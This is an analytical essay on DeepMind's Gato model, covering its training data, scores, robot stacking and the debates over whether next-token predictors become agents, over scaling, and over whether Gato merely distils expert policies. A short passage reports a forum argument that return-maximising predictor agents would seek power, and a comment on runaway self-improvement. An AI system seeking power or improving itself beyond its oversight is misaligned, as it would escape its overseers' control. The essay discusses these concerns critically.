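2. The model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the program draws one at random according to these probabilities. For an arm with several motors, it draws the first motor's token, adds it to the sequence, draws the second motor's token, and so on.
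3. When the action is complete, the program turns its tokens back into button presses or torques and sends them to the environment, which carries them out.

The program gets the number of tokens in an action from the environment's specification. The loop is simpler for text because the model just continues the sequence.

The demonstration fills the whole context window, so new observations and actions soon begin to push it out. After 46 steps of Atari, the window contains only Gato's own play. When running the model, Reed and colleagues therefore added a memory that keeps some of its internal results from earlier parts of the sequence. They found that this helped, even though they had trained the model without it. Gato still processes its own earlier actions as if an expert had chosen them, which can lead to false inferences, a problem known as self-delusion.

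### The training data and the size of the network

The training data came from 596 control tasks and eight collections of text and images. The last column of the table gives the share of training sequences from each source.

| Source | What it contains | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab | First-person tasks in a simulated 3D world | 254 | 9.4% |
| Atari, two sets | Video games | 79 | 19.5% |
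| DeepMind Control Suite, four versions | Simulated bodies that balance, reach or walk | 110 | 17.8% |
| BabyAI | Following written instructions on a grid | 46 | 9.1% |
| Meta-World | Tasks for a simulated robot arm | 45 | 9.0% |
| Modular RL | Simulated walkers and hoppers of various shapes | 38 | 8.2% |
| Procgen | Atari-like games with generated levels | 16 | 5.3% |
| Block stacking | One simulated and one real robot arm | 2 | 2.7% |
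| Other control | Box-pushing puzzles, arm manipulation and a simulated playroom | 6 | 4.3% |
| Text | Web pages, books, news and code | | 6.7% |
| Images with text | Captions, questions about pictures and illustrated web pages | | 8.0% |

By this measure, control tasks made up 85.3% of Gato's training. The recordings of these tasks mostly came from strong reinforcement learning agents, each built for a single domain. For each Atari game, for example, the researchers trained an agent called Muesli for 200 million steps and recorded about 20,000 of its episodes. The BabyAI recordings instead came from a hand-written program that solves the puzzles using information a player does not have. Few demonstrations came from people, so Gato learned to act mainly by copying agents that had already learned the same tasks.

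*Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still describes Gato as the policy trained on the most diverse set of sequential decision tasks, and notes that training general policies from scratch takes a lot of computing power. Gato's method also depends on data from experts that someone has already trained or programmed. For a task that no machine can yet do, there is no such expert, so people have to collect demonstrations by hand.

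The network is a transformer with 24 layers and 1.18 billion parameters, or weights. That was small for 2022; Google's language model PaLM, released a month earlier, had 540 billion. Reed and colleagues chose the size so that Gato could control a real robot in real time. The robot needs a new command 20 times per second, which leaves 50 milliseconds for each one, and a larger network takes longer to compute its answer. Even at this size, they had to shorten the context to a single step when Gato ran on the robot. Because the same network also handled chat and captioning, the robot's control rate limited its size for those tasks too, although a slow answer does much less harm there.

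DeepMind trained Gato for 1 million steps, each with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 524 billion tokens in total. Training took about four days on a 16 by 16 array of TPU v3 chips, Google's processors for machine learning.

Gato trained on some of its data much more often than the rest. The control recordings contain about 1.5 trillion tokens, nearly three quarters of them from versions of the Control Suite in which the researchers randomly changed the bodies' sizes, weights and joints. Reed and colleagues gave these versions a small share of the training, so Gato trained on only about 3% of their tokens. The recordings of the 51 standard Atari games contain just 1.26 billion tokens but made up 9.5% of the training, so Gato went through them about 40 times.

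### Scores on the tasks it had trained on

Reed and colleagues chose not to report how well Gato predicted recordings it had not seen, because this did not correlate well with its scores when it acted on held-out tasks. As with the Pong clone, a low average error on an expert's games doesn't show that the model can recover from its own mistakes.

They measured play instead. Gato attempted each simulated task 50 times, and they placed its average score $G$ on a scale between a random policy's score $R$ and the expert's score $E$:

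$$100 \times \frac{G - R}{E - R}$$

If random play earns 20 points and the expert earns 220, a score of 120 counts as 50%. The expert for each task is the system whose play Gato copied.

Gato scored above 50%, relative to expert performance, on more than 450 tasks. Reed and colleagues give the total as 604, but this seems to include the eight text and image datasets, which have no expert score for comparison. Out of the 596 control tasks, 450 would be about three quarters.

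That is a broad result for one set of weights, but the count depends heavily on how one divides the data into tasks. The 110 Control Suite tasks are about 30 tasks in up to four versions, which differ in whether the model sees measurements or images and in how much the body changes. DeepMind Lab supplied 237 hand-built levels, about 40% of the control tasks. Each level uses nearly the same map in every episode and changes mainly details like lighting and wall colour, so testing Gato on one comes close to repeating what it saw in training.

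For three of the other domains, Reed and colleagues report how many tasks passed each threshold:

| Domain | Tasks | Above 50% of expert | Above 80% of expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 45 | 44 | 35 |
| BabyAI | 46 | 46 | 43 |
| Control Suite, from measurements | 30 | 21 | 18 |

In Meta-World, Gato was usually good but rarely matched the expert, and it passed 90% in only three tasks. In the Control Suite, it tended to do well or fail. It scored between 50% and 80% on only three of the 30 tasks, and below 50% on nine. This may have to do with the tasks themselves, since a body that has to balance either stays up or falls over, and a slightly worse policy can lose most of the points.

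BabyAI's hardest level, BossLevel, combines the skills of the others. Gato scored 75% on it after training on about 100,000 recorded episodes for each level. Two earlier models, trained only on BossLevel with a million demonstrations, scored 77% and 90%. Gato nearly matched the weaker one with a tenth as many demonstrations of that level, but it had also trained on millions of episodes from the easier levels, which probably helped because they use the same instructions and objects.

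Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 of the 51 standard Atari games, including Pong, and more than doubled it in 11. It scored below the human average in the other 28, although the agents that generated its training data surpassed that average in most of the 51. Those agents still outperform Gato, and Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger network or offline reinforcement learning might close the gap.

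All these scores come from a single trained model, because repeating the whole process several times would have cost too much. Reed and colleagues report no statistically significant differences among several models they compared on parts of the benchmark.

### Stacking blocks with a real arm

The robot benchmark came closer to testing Gato in a new situation. A robot arm over a basket of three blocks has 20 seconds to put the red block on the blue one and ignore the green one. The blocks are not simple cubes, and some shapes slide or roll off easily. The program receives two camera images and the position of the arm, but not the positions of the blocks.

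In the harder version of the benchmark, called Skill Generalization, the robot must stack five sets of three shapes that are left out of the training data. Gato had trained on 387,000 successful attempts in simulation and about 15,000 on the real arm, all with other shapes. The researchers gave it 200 attempts on the real robot with each of the five sets. In the easier version, Skill Mastery, the training data includes the test shapes, and the researchers tested an earlier version of Gato's architecture. In both versions, they compared the results with those of a behavioural cloning model that had learned only to stack blocks. The table shows success rates in percent.

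| Test | Model | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen shapes | Gato | 24.5 | 33 | 50.5 | 76.5 | 66.5 | 50.2 |
| Unseen shapes | Stacking-only clone | 23 | 39.3 | 39.3 | 77.5 | 66 | 49 |
| Trained shapes | Gato, earlier version | 58 | 57.6 | 78.5 | 89 | 95.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained shapes | Stacking-only clone | 75.6 | 60.8 | 70.8 | 87.8 | 78.3 | 74.6 |

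On unseen shapes, the two models perform about equally well. With 1,000 attempts, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 1.2 points. Gato could also play Atari and answer questions, which made it neither worse nor noticeably better at stacking. If skills from its other tasks had carried over to the robot, one would expect some advantage here.

The "unseen" test differed from training only in the shapes used. The arm, the cameras, the colours and the goal were all the same. A model trained without any of Gato's other data did just as well, so the ability to handle new shapes came from practising on many different ones.

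### Chat and captions

Reed and colleagues give samples instead of scores for language and images, and call these abilities rudimentary. The captions are a fair sample because the researchers took photographs from a standard collection in order and printed Gato's first three captions for each. Many are roughly right, but the three captions for one picture of a man had him holding a plate of food, a banana and a slice of cake, and another caption described a man biting a kite on a construction site.

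The researchers selected the conversations by hand, so the examples probably show Gato at its best. Gato correctly named Paris as the capital of France. When someone asked it for a poem, it replied that it didn't know what to write. Reed and colleagues say that its replies are usually relevant but often superficial or wrong, and that a larger model would probably do better.

That seems likely, because Gato was much smaller than the best language models of its time and text made up a small part of its training sequences. But these results do little to support Reed and colleagues' hope, stated in their introduction, that language could serve as common ground between very different bodies and tasks. Gato could follow BabyAI's simple written instructions on a grid and chat a little. None of the reported tests required it to use what it had learned from web text to choose actions in a game or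 with the robot.

Reed and colleagues also examined how the network organises its tasks. They took 100 episodes from each of 11 tasks, recorded the vectors halfway through the network, and plotted them so that similar vectors lay close together. Episodes of the same task formed clear clusters, and tasks from the same domain lay near each other. The vectors for illustrated web pages largely overlapped with those for plain text, while tasks involving actions formed their own clusters. The network therefore clearly distinguished between its tasks. The plot can't show whether it also uses the same calculations for several of them, since two tasks may share a skill and still differ enough to form separate clusters.

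### What one domain at a time could achieve

Reed and colleagues also trained two models on a single domain each, with the same method, and both did much better there than Gato.

DeepMind's researchers trained a network of Gato's size on only the 51 standard Atari games. It beat the average human in 44 of them, compared with Gato's 23. In the other seven, the agents that produced the training recordings scored below the human average, so the specialist network beat the average human in every game where its data contained better-than-average play. Predicting recorded actions was evidently enough to learn these games well from good recordings, so something other than this training method must explain Gato's weaker results.

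Reed and colleagues took the difference as a sign that a larger Gato would do better, since Gato had the same number of weights as the specialist but used them for hundreds of other tasks as well. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate size. The 51 games made up all of the specialist's data and less than a tenth of Gato's, so the specialist probably also trained on them far more. Training on very different tasks may also have interfered with learning the games. A larger network would help most if Gato had too little capacity, but longer training on Atari might have been enough if it had trained on the games too little. The researchers' separate test of three model sizes is relevant to this question.

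The Meta-World specialist had 79 million parameters, only a fifteenth of Gato's size. The researchers trained a separate reinforcement learning agent for each of the benchmark's 50 tasks, then trained the small network to imitate all of them, a procedure called distillation. It succeeded in 96.6% of attempts on average, and as far as Reed and colleagues knew, no single agent had come so close to 100% on this benchmark before. This result is not directly comparable with Gato's scores, which are percentages of an expert's score on 45 tasks rather than success rates on 50. Still, Gato came within 10% of its experts in only three tasks, even though its access to the physics simulator's internal state made its conditions easier.

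A small transformer could learn 50 simulated robot-arm tasks and perform them at nearly full strength if it was trained on nothing else. In 2022, specialists were still the best choice for playing Atari or controlling a simulated arm, but each domain needed a separate network.

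## The view that a model trained to predict agents becomes one

The readers most impressed by Gato were more interested in its training method than in its scores. They concluded that a model trained to predict goal-directed behaviour has to model the goal, so it acts as an agent once a machine carries out its predictions. They also concluded that the same method needs only more parameters, data and computing power to produce very general ability. Either conclusion could be true without the other, since a predictor might pursue goals without ever becoming very capable, or become very capable at copying without pursuing any goals.

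### From predicting a goal to pursuing it

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern counts prediction among the purely informational jobs of a tool AI. Under that definition, a network trained only by next-token prediction looks like a tool, however large it is. The first claim is that it may be a secret agent, for roughly these reasons:

1. The recordings come from people or programs that pursue goals.
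2. To predict their actions well across many situations, a model has to represent what they are trying to achieve and which actions would help.
3. Next-token prediction, with enough data, produces a model that predicts well across many situations.
4. When a program carries out each predicted action and returns the new observation, the model next predicts what someone with that goal would do from there.

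If all four hold, the system as a whole keeps steering towards the goal, although nobody gave it one.

The first premise fits Gato's control data, which mostly came from reinforcement learning agents trained to raise their return. The fourth describes Gato's run-time loop. Suppose the robot arm drops a block. A model that represents the aim of stacking will predict that an expert would reach for the block again, and the arm will do so. Persisting like this after a disturbance is a large part of what people mean by an agent. The third premise is reliable only in situations like those in the recordings, because of the compounding mistakes that Levine and colleagues analysed.

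The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is also the easiest to doubt. A model can often copy an action from surface cues without representing the action's purpose.

### Copying an action without its purpose

Suppose someone records a driver's trip to work every day for a year. A model could predict nearly every turn, such as left at the church or right at the bridge, from visible landmarks without representing the office at all. If roadworks then closed the bridge, a model that had learned the destination and the street map would predict a detour, but the model that relied on landmarks would have little basis for a prediction.

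If the recordings covered thousands of drivers, destinations and closed roads, the list of landmarks and turns would become enormous, and the network could predict well with less capacity by learning about destinations. So whether the second premise is true depends on how varied the data is compared with what the network can memorise. Testing this requires situations where following the cue and pursuing the goal lead to different actions.

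Gato had little need to learn goals for some of its tasks. In the hand-built DeepMind Lab levels, whose maps hardly change, a model can do much of the task by linking views to movements. In Pong, a model can reproduce most of a good player's button presses by moving the paddle to the height of the ball, without using the score.

BabyAI is better evidence for the premise. Gato did well on nearly all the tasks, and a fixed list of cues would not be enough for that, because the grids vary and the instruction names the object to reach. But the goal is written in the input, and following a written instruction is easier than inferring an unstated aim from behaviour.

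The demonstrations Reed and colleagues used as prompts come closest to a test of inference, since the model has to work out the task from an example. However, Gato had trained on the same 45 Meta-World tasks, so it could have recognised which one was under way without understanding the goal behind the arm's movements. A demonstration of a task outside the training data would better distinguish recognition from inference.

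Modelling a goal also differs from having one. Training rewards a model for predicting the recorded actions, including the expert's mistakes. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent* describes a small Decision Transformer trained to simulate two versions of one agent, one of which chooses its actions slightly more randomly. A perfect predictor of the more random version would reproduce its extra mistakes, whereas an agent with the same goal would try to avoid them.

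Suppose 70% of the recorded drivers at a junction turn towards the office and 30% turn towards the gym. The best predictor gives those same probabilities, so a program that samples from them will drive to the gym three times in ten, which someone who wanted to get to the office would never do. After the turn, the model's input contains the road to the gym, and its next predictions will be those of a driver heading there. The system then pursues one destination quite consistently, though the destination was determined by chance and context.

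The most defensible form of the first claim seems to me to be that a predictor in a loop can behave like an agent for as long as its context keeps indicating the same goal. Such a predictor has less of a fixed goal of its own than a system trained by online reinforcement learning, which makes successful actions more probable and other actions less probable. For Gato, the indication comes mostly from the prompt at first, and later it has to come from the screen and Gato's own recent actions.

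### Choosing the action with the best predicted return

A model that also predicts returns can become an agent more directly. *Language Models can be Utility-Maximising Agents*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes how. A transformer learns to continue sequences of states, actions and rewards. The reward entry also includes the total reward expected in future. At run time, a program appends each possible action to the sequence in turn, reads the predicted future reward, and carries out the action with the highest prediction. Decision Transformer uses a faster approximation that sacrifices some performance, specifying a high return and letting the model predict one action.

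The second premise hardly matters here, because the program chooses and the model only has to predict returns. The post concludes that such agents would seek power, since power helps with almost any goal, and that nobody should count on language models never becoming agent-like. According to the post, these agents would also be less capable than ordinary transformers, because each needs special training for its task. The procedure would not work with Gato, because its training sequences contained no rewards, but it does fit the return-predicting models of Janner and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues.

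A reply under the post describes one way these predictions can go wrong. In a simplified version, a coin is equally likely to be in the left or the right box. The recorded expert has seen where it is and always opens the correct box, so the opened box contains the coin in every recording. The model will therefore predict a coin for either choice, but a player who has not seen the coin will find it only half the time.

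Write $X$ for the hidden location, $A$ for the box opened and $U$ for the reward. The recordings give

$$P(X, U \mid A) = P(X \mid A)\,P(U \mid A, X)$$

in which opening the left box makes it certain that the coin is there. For a player who chooses without looking, the right formula is

$$P'(X, U \mid A) = P(X)\,P(U \mid A, X)$$

which leaves the probability at one half. The commenter points out that this correction needs information that the expert's recordings never contain, namely what happens when someone picks the wrong box.

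Gato faced the same difficulty in BabyAI, where the program that made the recordings used information a player lacks. Once Gato has walked towards a closed door, its movement resembles that of an expert who knows the target is behind it, and Gato may then act as though it knew this too. This is the self-delusion that Reed and colleagues mention. The behaviour would still be directed at a goal, so the problem is more a reason to doubt a predictor's competence as an agent than to doubt that it is one.

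### "It's all about scale now"

Reed and colleagues made the second claim cautiously. They hypothesised that scaling up data, computing power and parameters, while steadily widening the range of tasks, could produce a generally capable agent. They expected performance on all tasks to rise with scale, and thought a larger, refined version of the same approach could yield a useful general-purpose agent. They also expected faster hardware to let larger networks run quickly enough to control a robot in real time.

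Nando de Freitas, the paper's last-listed author, was far less reserved. On 14 May 2022 he responded on Twitter to an opinion piece that had called Gato a neat bundle of narrow models. The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* (2022) reproduces his posts, which begin, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He wrote that the remaining work was to make models bigger, safer, more efficient with computing power and faster at producing output, with smarter memory, more kinds of input, "innovative data" and "on/offline", presumably the two forms of reinforcement learning. He wrote that solving these "scaling challenges" would deliver artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

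De Freitas acknowledged that several items on the list are research problems. Gato's memory was short, and he named S4, a type of network designed for long sequences, as an example of the work the field needed. He thought "philosophy about symbols", the view that AI needs built-in machinery for manipulating symbols, was unnecessary. He argued that large networks could learn to create and use symbols like any other tool.

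De Freitas's list also weakens the link between the two claims. If the larger system learned partly from its own attempts and their rewards, its success would no longer show that prediction alone can produce a capable agent. A supporter of the first claim should want a bigger Gato trained exactly as before, but de Freitas wanted whatever would make the system work.

In *What game over for the latest paradigm*, Gary Marcus describes the hypothesis as the idea that AGI might arise from larger scale without fundamental new innovation. Marcus, a prominent critic of that idea, writes that de Freitas never replied to the problems he raised. In his first response, quoted by The Next Web, Marcus acknowledged that de Freitas knew larger models would not be enough. So part of their disagreement was about what counts as a fundamental innovation. De Freitas lists better memory as a scaling challenge,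 but someone else could reasonably call it a missing component. They also disagreed about how to build AGI, since Marcus thought its builders would have to learn from how humans reason and understand the physical world.

In a July 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, described Gato as "pushing prediction to the maximum" and said that prediction seemed fundamental to intelligence. He called Gato "just the beginning" and said that it could be scaled up massively and that DeepMind was already doing so. He also suggested testing AI on thousands and perhaps eventually millions of tasks, compared with Gato's roughly 600.

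In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Reed and colleagues, one commenter used the published figures to estimate that Gato's training run cost about $49,000, assuming 256 chips running for four days at $2 per chip per hour. The same commenter put the cost of Google's language model PaLM at more than $11 million, and calculated that a similar budget could pay for a model about 106 times the size of Gato. The Gato estimate leaves out the cost of training the agents that Gato copied. A model a hundred times larger would also need many more recordings, and data came up in the discussion as a possible bottleneck.

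In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern described a successor, "Gato2", that should be able to handle many kinds of task, including robotics, programming, conversation, image generation, games and filling in web forms. He imagined that, given a written description of a new task, it would write the program connecting it to the task, including the reward function. Agents might then quickly change from fiddly research projects into products that people could fine-tune.

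He was less sure that Gato2 would generalise in remarkable ways. A model with so many tasks must first memorise a great deal, because each memorised fact lowers the loss a lot, while a general skill such as reasoning helps only with an occasional token. This is a scaling supporter's version of the worry about surface cues. The model learns the cues first because they lower the loss sooner, and it may need to be large and train for a long time before learning goals improves its predictions. On this account, Gato's modest size could explain why the evidence of goal modelling is weak, but its size isn't evidence that it models goals.

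Gwern later wrote that the outcome of this prediction is unknown. By his account, ChatGPT's success led Google to merge its two AI laboratories and focus DeepMind on the Gemini language models, which ended the Gato research. The existing tests of scaling therefore come from smaller comparisons and from other systems.

### Why Gwern thought interference had vanished

The most specific argument for scaling came from Gwern, in a comment on LessWrong. For years, training one network on several Atari games had made it worse at each of them. Less than four years before Gato, researchers considered it a triumph when PopArt, a carefully engineered DeepMind method, let one network play 57 Atari games at a mediocre level. Gato added robots, 3D worlds, web pages and photographs, and DeepMind simply trained on everything at once. Gwern concluded that the ability to learn many tasks together was another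 benefit of scale.

A comment under *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, also treats Gato as strong evidence that future AI will consist of single, very general models instead of many specialised services. The reason it gives is that the old failures had "already largely vanished" in such a small network.

The historical contrast is real, but size is only one of the things that changed. PopArt corrects for differences in scoring between games, which otherwise let games that award thousands of points dominate training over those that award only a few. Gato is trained by behavioural cloning with a loss that doesn't depend on game scores, so the same method would have removed this source of interference in a small network as well. Removing it would also help explain why the sequence models of Lee and colleagues did better on 41 games than their online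 reinforcement learning agent.

Another commenter on LessWrong thought that the earlier failures came from the data. Atari games are few and not very varied, so a network can rely on features that work in one game and are useless in the next. Real photographs and text vary in so many connected ways that a network has to learn features that are useful elsewhere. If so, adding web data to the Atari data might help even without a larger network.

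Interference may also have persisted, and it is one possible reason Gato played Atari so much worse than the network of the same size trained only on those games.

Even if the tasks did not interfere with each other at all, they might not help each other. The same commenter noted that a network of Gato's size could give about a tenth of its parameters, or 100 million, to each broad domain, and that this is plenty for many control tasks. The Meta-World specialist had even fewer. Dividing the network this way would amount to distilling many experts into separate parts of it. Gwern's argument establishes that one simple training method could put a surprising variety of skills in one model, but the scaling claim requires more than that.

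### Could Gato plan?

Sceptics in the same forum discussions objected that Gato could not plan, as an agent must. In the thread on the paper by Reed and colleagues, one commenter raised this objection after another suggested calling Gato an AGI below human level. When someone replied that Atari and block stacking require some planning, the sceptic pointed out that Gato had trained on both. The sceptic argued that Gato "just" did mimicry and could not take a new task, simulate the results of several possible actions, and use them to extend its abilities.

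The sceptic cited Dreamer as a better design, an agent that learns to predict how its environment responds and then trains on those predictions. Gato never learned to predict observations, so it has no comparable world model to train on.

The most interesting reply was to ask in what sense Gato had not already learned to plan through its extensive training in one-step prediction. The box-pushing puzzles in Gato's data show how this could happen. Pushing a box into a corner can make a puzzle unsolvable many moves later, so a skilled player avoids it. A network that reliably predicts the player's next move in unfamiliar layouts must account for those later consequences in its calculations, even if it never outputs a picture of them.

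This is a good reply to a sceptic who thinks a system trained on single steps can only consider single steps. But Gato computes each token with one pass through 24 layers, and uses the same amount of computation for an easy move as for a hard one. The planner of Janner and colleagues can examine more candidates or look further ahead on problems that need it, if there is time. So Gato may have learned a limited kind of planning for familiar problems, but not the open-ended kind the sceptic had in mind. Its scores don't show whether this is true, because almost all of them come from tasks it was trained on.

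Commenters in the thread also disagreed about learning at run time. The defender noted that a network with fixed weights can still adapt to what is in its context, as GPT-3 does, and that Meta-World and Procgen encourage this because their tasks or levels vary. The sceptic answered that with a context window of about a thousand tokens, Gato would soon forget what it had learned.

A related objection on LessWrong concerned subgoals. Someone had asked whether a system like Gato might start improving itself without limit if it were trained on computer code and machine learning papers. The objector said it would not, because it had no integrated world model for long-term planning and no mechanism for turning a useful means into a goal. A person who realizes that more money would help with a project may start trying to earn it, whereas Gato copies the behavior in its training examples from similar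 situations.

Gato can still carry out subgoals that its experts had. If the recorded expert fetches a key before going to a locked door, Gato will learn to fetch keys, and its behavior will look the same as that of an agent that understands why the key is useful. An imitator and a planner behave differently only when the useful means is one that no expert used. For instance, if the wall has a gap next to the locked door, a planner with a good world model would walk through the gap, while an imitator would still fetch the key.

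The sceptic in the first thread expected a scaled-up Gato to improve at a steady, predictable rate, and thought that with enough scale it could even become generally intelligent. But the sceptic thought most of that intelligence would come from the added demonstrations, and expected methods that experiment and plan to eventually improve faster.

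## The view that Gato only stored copies of existing policies

Many readers of Gato's results asked what the model could do that the agents it copied could not. Some argued that DeepMind had carried out a large distillation, training one network to reproduce the behaviour of many others, and that this network was no more general than the others taken together.

### A drive full of trained models

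A machine learning practitioner argued for this view in a 2022 comment on LessWrong. The commenter agreed that Gato had packed many learned policies into one fairly small set of weights, but saw no sign that it had done anything more, such as using what it learned from one kind of task to do better at another.

The commenter imagined a cloud drive that holds all the expert models, with a short script for choosing which one to load. This system could play Atari, walk and stack blocks, and with a mediocre language model added, it could also chat. Few people would call it a general agent, because the models have no effect on each other. On this view, putting a demonstration in Gato's prompt serves the same purpose as choosing which model to load.

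A policy stored on the drive can still work in situations that were not in its training data, so the comparison doesn't imply that Gato only replays recordings. The stacking-only clone did as well as Gato with new block shapes. Gato's success with those shapes is therefore not evidence against the comparison.

A drive holding the expert policies would outperform Gato on most of the control tasks, since Gato usually fell short of its experts. It would also need far fewer than 596 files. According to the appendix by Reed and colleagues, one agent produced the recordings for all 254 DeepMind Lab tasks, more than two fifths of the total. The agent had trained on only 18 of these tasks, and the researchers ran it on the others without further training. Much of Gato's breadth therefore already existed in one earlier agent. That agent's scores may also have been easier to approach on the tasks it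 had never practised.

Training the expert agents took a lot of work. The Atari agents trained for 200 million steps on each of 79 games, or about 16 billion steps in total. For the simulated walkers and hoppers, the researchers trained an agent 30 times on each of 38 bodies, or 1,140 times in total. Anyone who has done this has working policies before they start on Gato.

The commenter therefore wanted Gato compared with a simpler way of learning a new task, which is to fine-tune the expert whose task is most similar. This avoids having to train Gato, and the expert is usually a smaller network, so each step of fine-tuning also takes less compute.

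Suppose training Gato costs $G$, and adapting it to a new task costs $f_G$, while adapting the nearest expert costs $f_E$. Both routes have already paid for the experts. Over $k$ new tasks, Gato is the cheaper choice only if

$$k\,(f_E - f_G) > G$$

Gato's initial training can be justified over enough new tasks, but only if adapting Gato to them takes less data than adapting the nearest expert.

That saving could be large in robotics, where recording demonstrations is slow. Reed and colleagues point out that a laboratory has to collect new data and retrain whenever it changes its robot hardware, which they give as a reason to want a generalist that can learn from few examples. This is a good reason, but it holds for Gato only if Gato adapts faster than a related specialist would.

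Some readers thought the block-stacking robot had already shown this, because Gato overtook the expert after fine-tuning on a modest number of demonstrations. The commenter objected that this expert had trained only on the original shapes, while the fine-tuned Gato had also practised on the new ones. The expert was a baseline for the test, not the best available specialist. Other researchers had already fine-tuned policies on recorded data for the same task with real robots, and the commenter believed their results were broadly similar.

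The commenter also thought the word "agent" was misleading, since a person still had to fine-tune Gato for each new task, just as with a model from the drive. The commenter believed that even a weak AGI would know how to fine-tune itself or do something equivalent. This was a fair description of Gato in 2022, but Reed and colleagues had considered adapting it through demonstrations in the prompt alone. They turned to fine-tuning because the context window was too short to hold enough of a demonstration. A model with a longer context window might not need a person to fine-tune it.

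### When the experts cannot be run

Gwern replied that people who want to train a model like Gato don't necessarily have to train the experts first, and may not be able to run them afterwards. Nobody trained a reinforcement learning agent to produce the photographs in Gato's data. The expert could be a person, whose skill can't be run as software, or a search program that is far too slow to use in practice. A network trained on the search program's choices might reproduce many of them in a fraction of a second, which would be useful even if it never improved on them.

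Sometimes only recordings of the original agents are available, because the agents no longer run on current software, their owners refuse to share them, or someone deleted them. In other cases, a researcher collects a huge number of attempts by random agents and keeps the few that succeeded. Access to those agents would be useless, but a model could still learn something from the successful attempts.

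Gwern's most interesting case is an expert that relies on information unavailable in normal use. In a simulation, a robot's controller can read the exact position of every object, so it can produce good demonstrations, but it can't run on a real robot that has only cameras. A second model can learn to choose the same actions from camera images and can then run on the real robot.

In BabyAI, for example, Gato's copy was useful in a way the original program was not. The program that produced the training data relied on extra information that an ordinary player doesn't have, but Gato learned to solve most of the same puzzles without it.

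But these cases are better evidence for imitation in general than for training one network on everything. A separate network could imitate the BabyAI program. Two earlier models trained only on the hardest level had done so, and both scored at least as well as Gato. Separate networks could also imitate recordings of people or deleted agents, and a drive could store one network for each.

Another commenter gave the example of a drone that has to fly through a warehouse. People could fly it for a while, and a model could learn from their flights without needing an earlier AI system.

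The critic answered that "RL policies" (policies from reinforcement learning) had been shorthand for all the sources of Gato's data, and that the control results were the ones everybody was discussing. The critic also denied that transfer was a special advantage of Gato. Fine-tuning any existing model is a way of using what it learned before, and researchers have several choices about how much to include in the earlier training:

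- They can train on one closely related task.
- They can train on a family of similar tasks, such as many jobs for the same robot arm.
- They can train on everything available, including tasks that probably won't help.

Gato is at the far end of this range. The critic thought somewhere in the middle was best, because similar tasks usually help each other most and unrelated ones can do harm. The critic admitted that a larger network might start to benefit from distant tasks, but said the same computing power could also be used for more training on relevant data.

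The critic overstated the evidence in claiming that Gato's control results improved when the researchers dropped the other data. Reed and colleagues tested this on four tasks kept out of training, and the model trained on all the data did best on two of them. That is too few tasks to establish a general benefit, but it is not the clear failure that the critic described.

The two sides also cared about different things. The critic wanted to know whether Gato would ever reach the Pareto frontier, where no alternative is at least as good in every respect, such as cost or performance, and better in at least one. The defender who had mentioned the drone cared more about what larger versions would do, and said outright that the frontier was not their concern. They could both be right, since a method can be a poor choice for an engineer in 2022 and still be an early version of something important.

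### Comparing Gato with DQN

Oliver Sourbut's *Gato's Generalisation* (2022) develops the distillation reading in more detail. Sourbut writes as a devil's advocate and says his considered opinion might differ. He expected major advances in artificial agents in the 2020s or 2030s, but did not think Gato was a step towards them.

Most of the techniques in Gato were familiar to him. Researchers already knew that behavioural cloning often works with enough expert examples, that transformers can handle inputs of different lengths, and that fine-tuning is usually faster than training from scratch. He thought Gato would be a respectable achievement if it was a new and efficient way to distil policies, and he wished DeepMind had presented it that way.

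To judge the efficiency, he compared Gato with DQN, which DeepMind had introduced in 2013 and published in an improved version in 2015. DQN learned each Atari game by playing it, without demonstrations. Sourbut estimates that the later version had a little over a million weights. Counting them layer by layer gives a somewhat higher figure:

$$8{,}192 + 32{,}768 + 36{,}864 + 1{,}605{,}632 + 9{,}216 \approx 1.7 \text{ million}$$

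The first three numbers are for layers that detect patterns on the screen. The fourth is for a layer that combines those patterns, and the last is for the layer that estimates the value of each of up to 18 actions. Gato has about 700 times as many weights.

That ratio is an unfair comparison, because each game needed its own DQN. Networks of this size for all 596 of Gato's control tasks would have about 1.0 billion weights in total, slightly fewer than Gato's 1.18 billion. Storing them would therefore take about as much space as storing Gato. They would also run much faster, since only one small network would have to run at a time.

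The comparison with DQN has limits. Gato's weights also had to store information about language and photographs, and its actual experts may have been much larger than DQN. Sourbut compares size, experience and computation, but not how well the systems played, and the agents that produced Gato's Atari data were much newer than DQN. He notes that each had about four times as much practice per game. He wanted a direct comparison between Gato and its own experts in number of weights and computation per action, and guessed that Gato would mostly come out worse.

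Gato's extra computation and weaker performance would not matter much if it had gained some general ability. If it needs more computation than any of the expert policies it imitates, plays worse than most of them and learns new tasks no faster, it would be hard to justify as an engineering choice. Its value would then be in showing that one network can hold such different skills.

### A possible switch inside the network

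Sourbut also guessed at how they fit. In his account, Gato first recognises the domain and task, then sends the information along a largely separate route learned for that task. The prompt would work almost like the script on the drive, although training would have produced the script and the files together.

Gato's input makes the first step, identifying the task, easy. Atari steps are much shorter than those for the real robot, so the separators come at different intervals, and button presses and motor commands use different ranges of numbers. A network could tell Atari from the robot by these patterns alone, without understanding anything in the images. Distinguishing two tasks for the same arm would be harder, but the demonstration in the prompt would help.

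He did not expect the division to be complete. The early layers might learn to detect edges, objects and other features useful in many tasks, and he thought most of Gato's ability to generalise would come from this. He did not expect to find a shared core for planning or strategy, and had the impression that most of Gato's creators would agree.

In the plot of Gato's internal vectors, different tasks form separate clusters, which is compatible with this guess. A commenter under Sourbut's post thought the tasks were far enough apart that someone should be able to trace each one's path through the network. But tasks that share calculations can also form separate clusters.

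The inputs alone might account for part of the pattern. Atari screens and joint angles enter the network as very different vectors, and a network with random weights would probably keep many of them apart. The same plot for an untrained copy of Gato would show how much of the separation came from learning. The plot also covers only one depth in the network, so it can't show where the processing of different tasks separates or whether it merges again.

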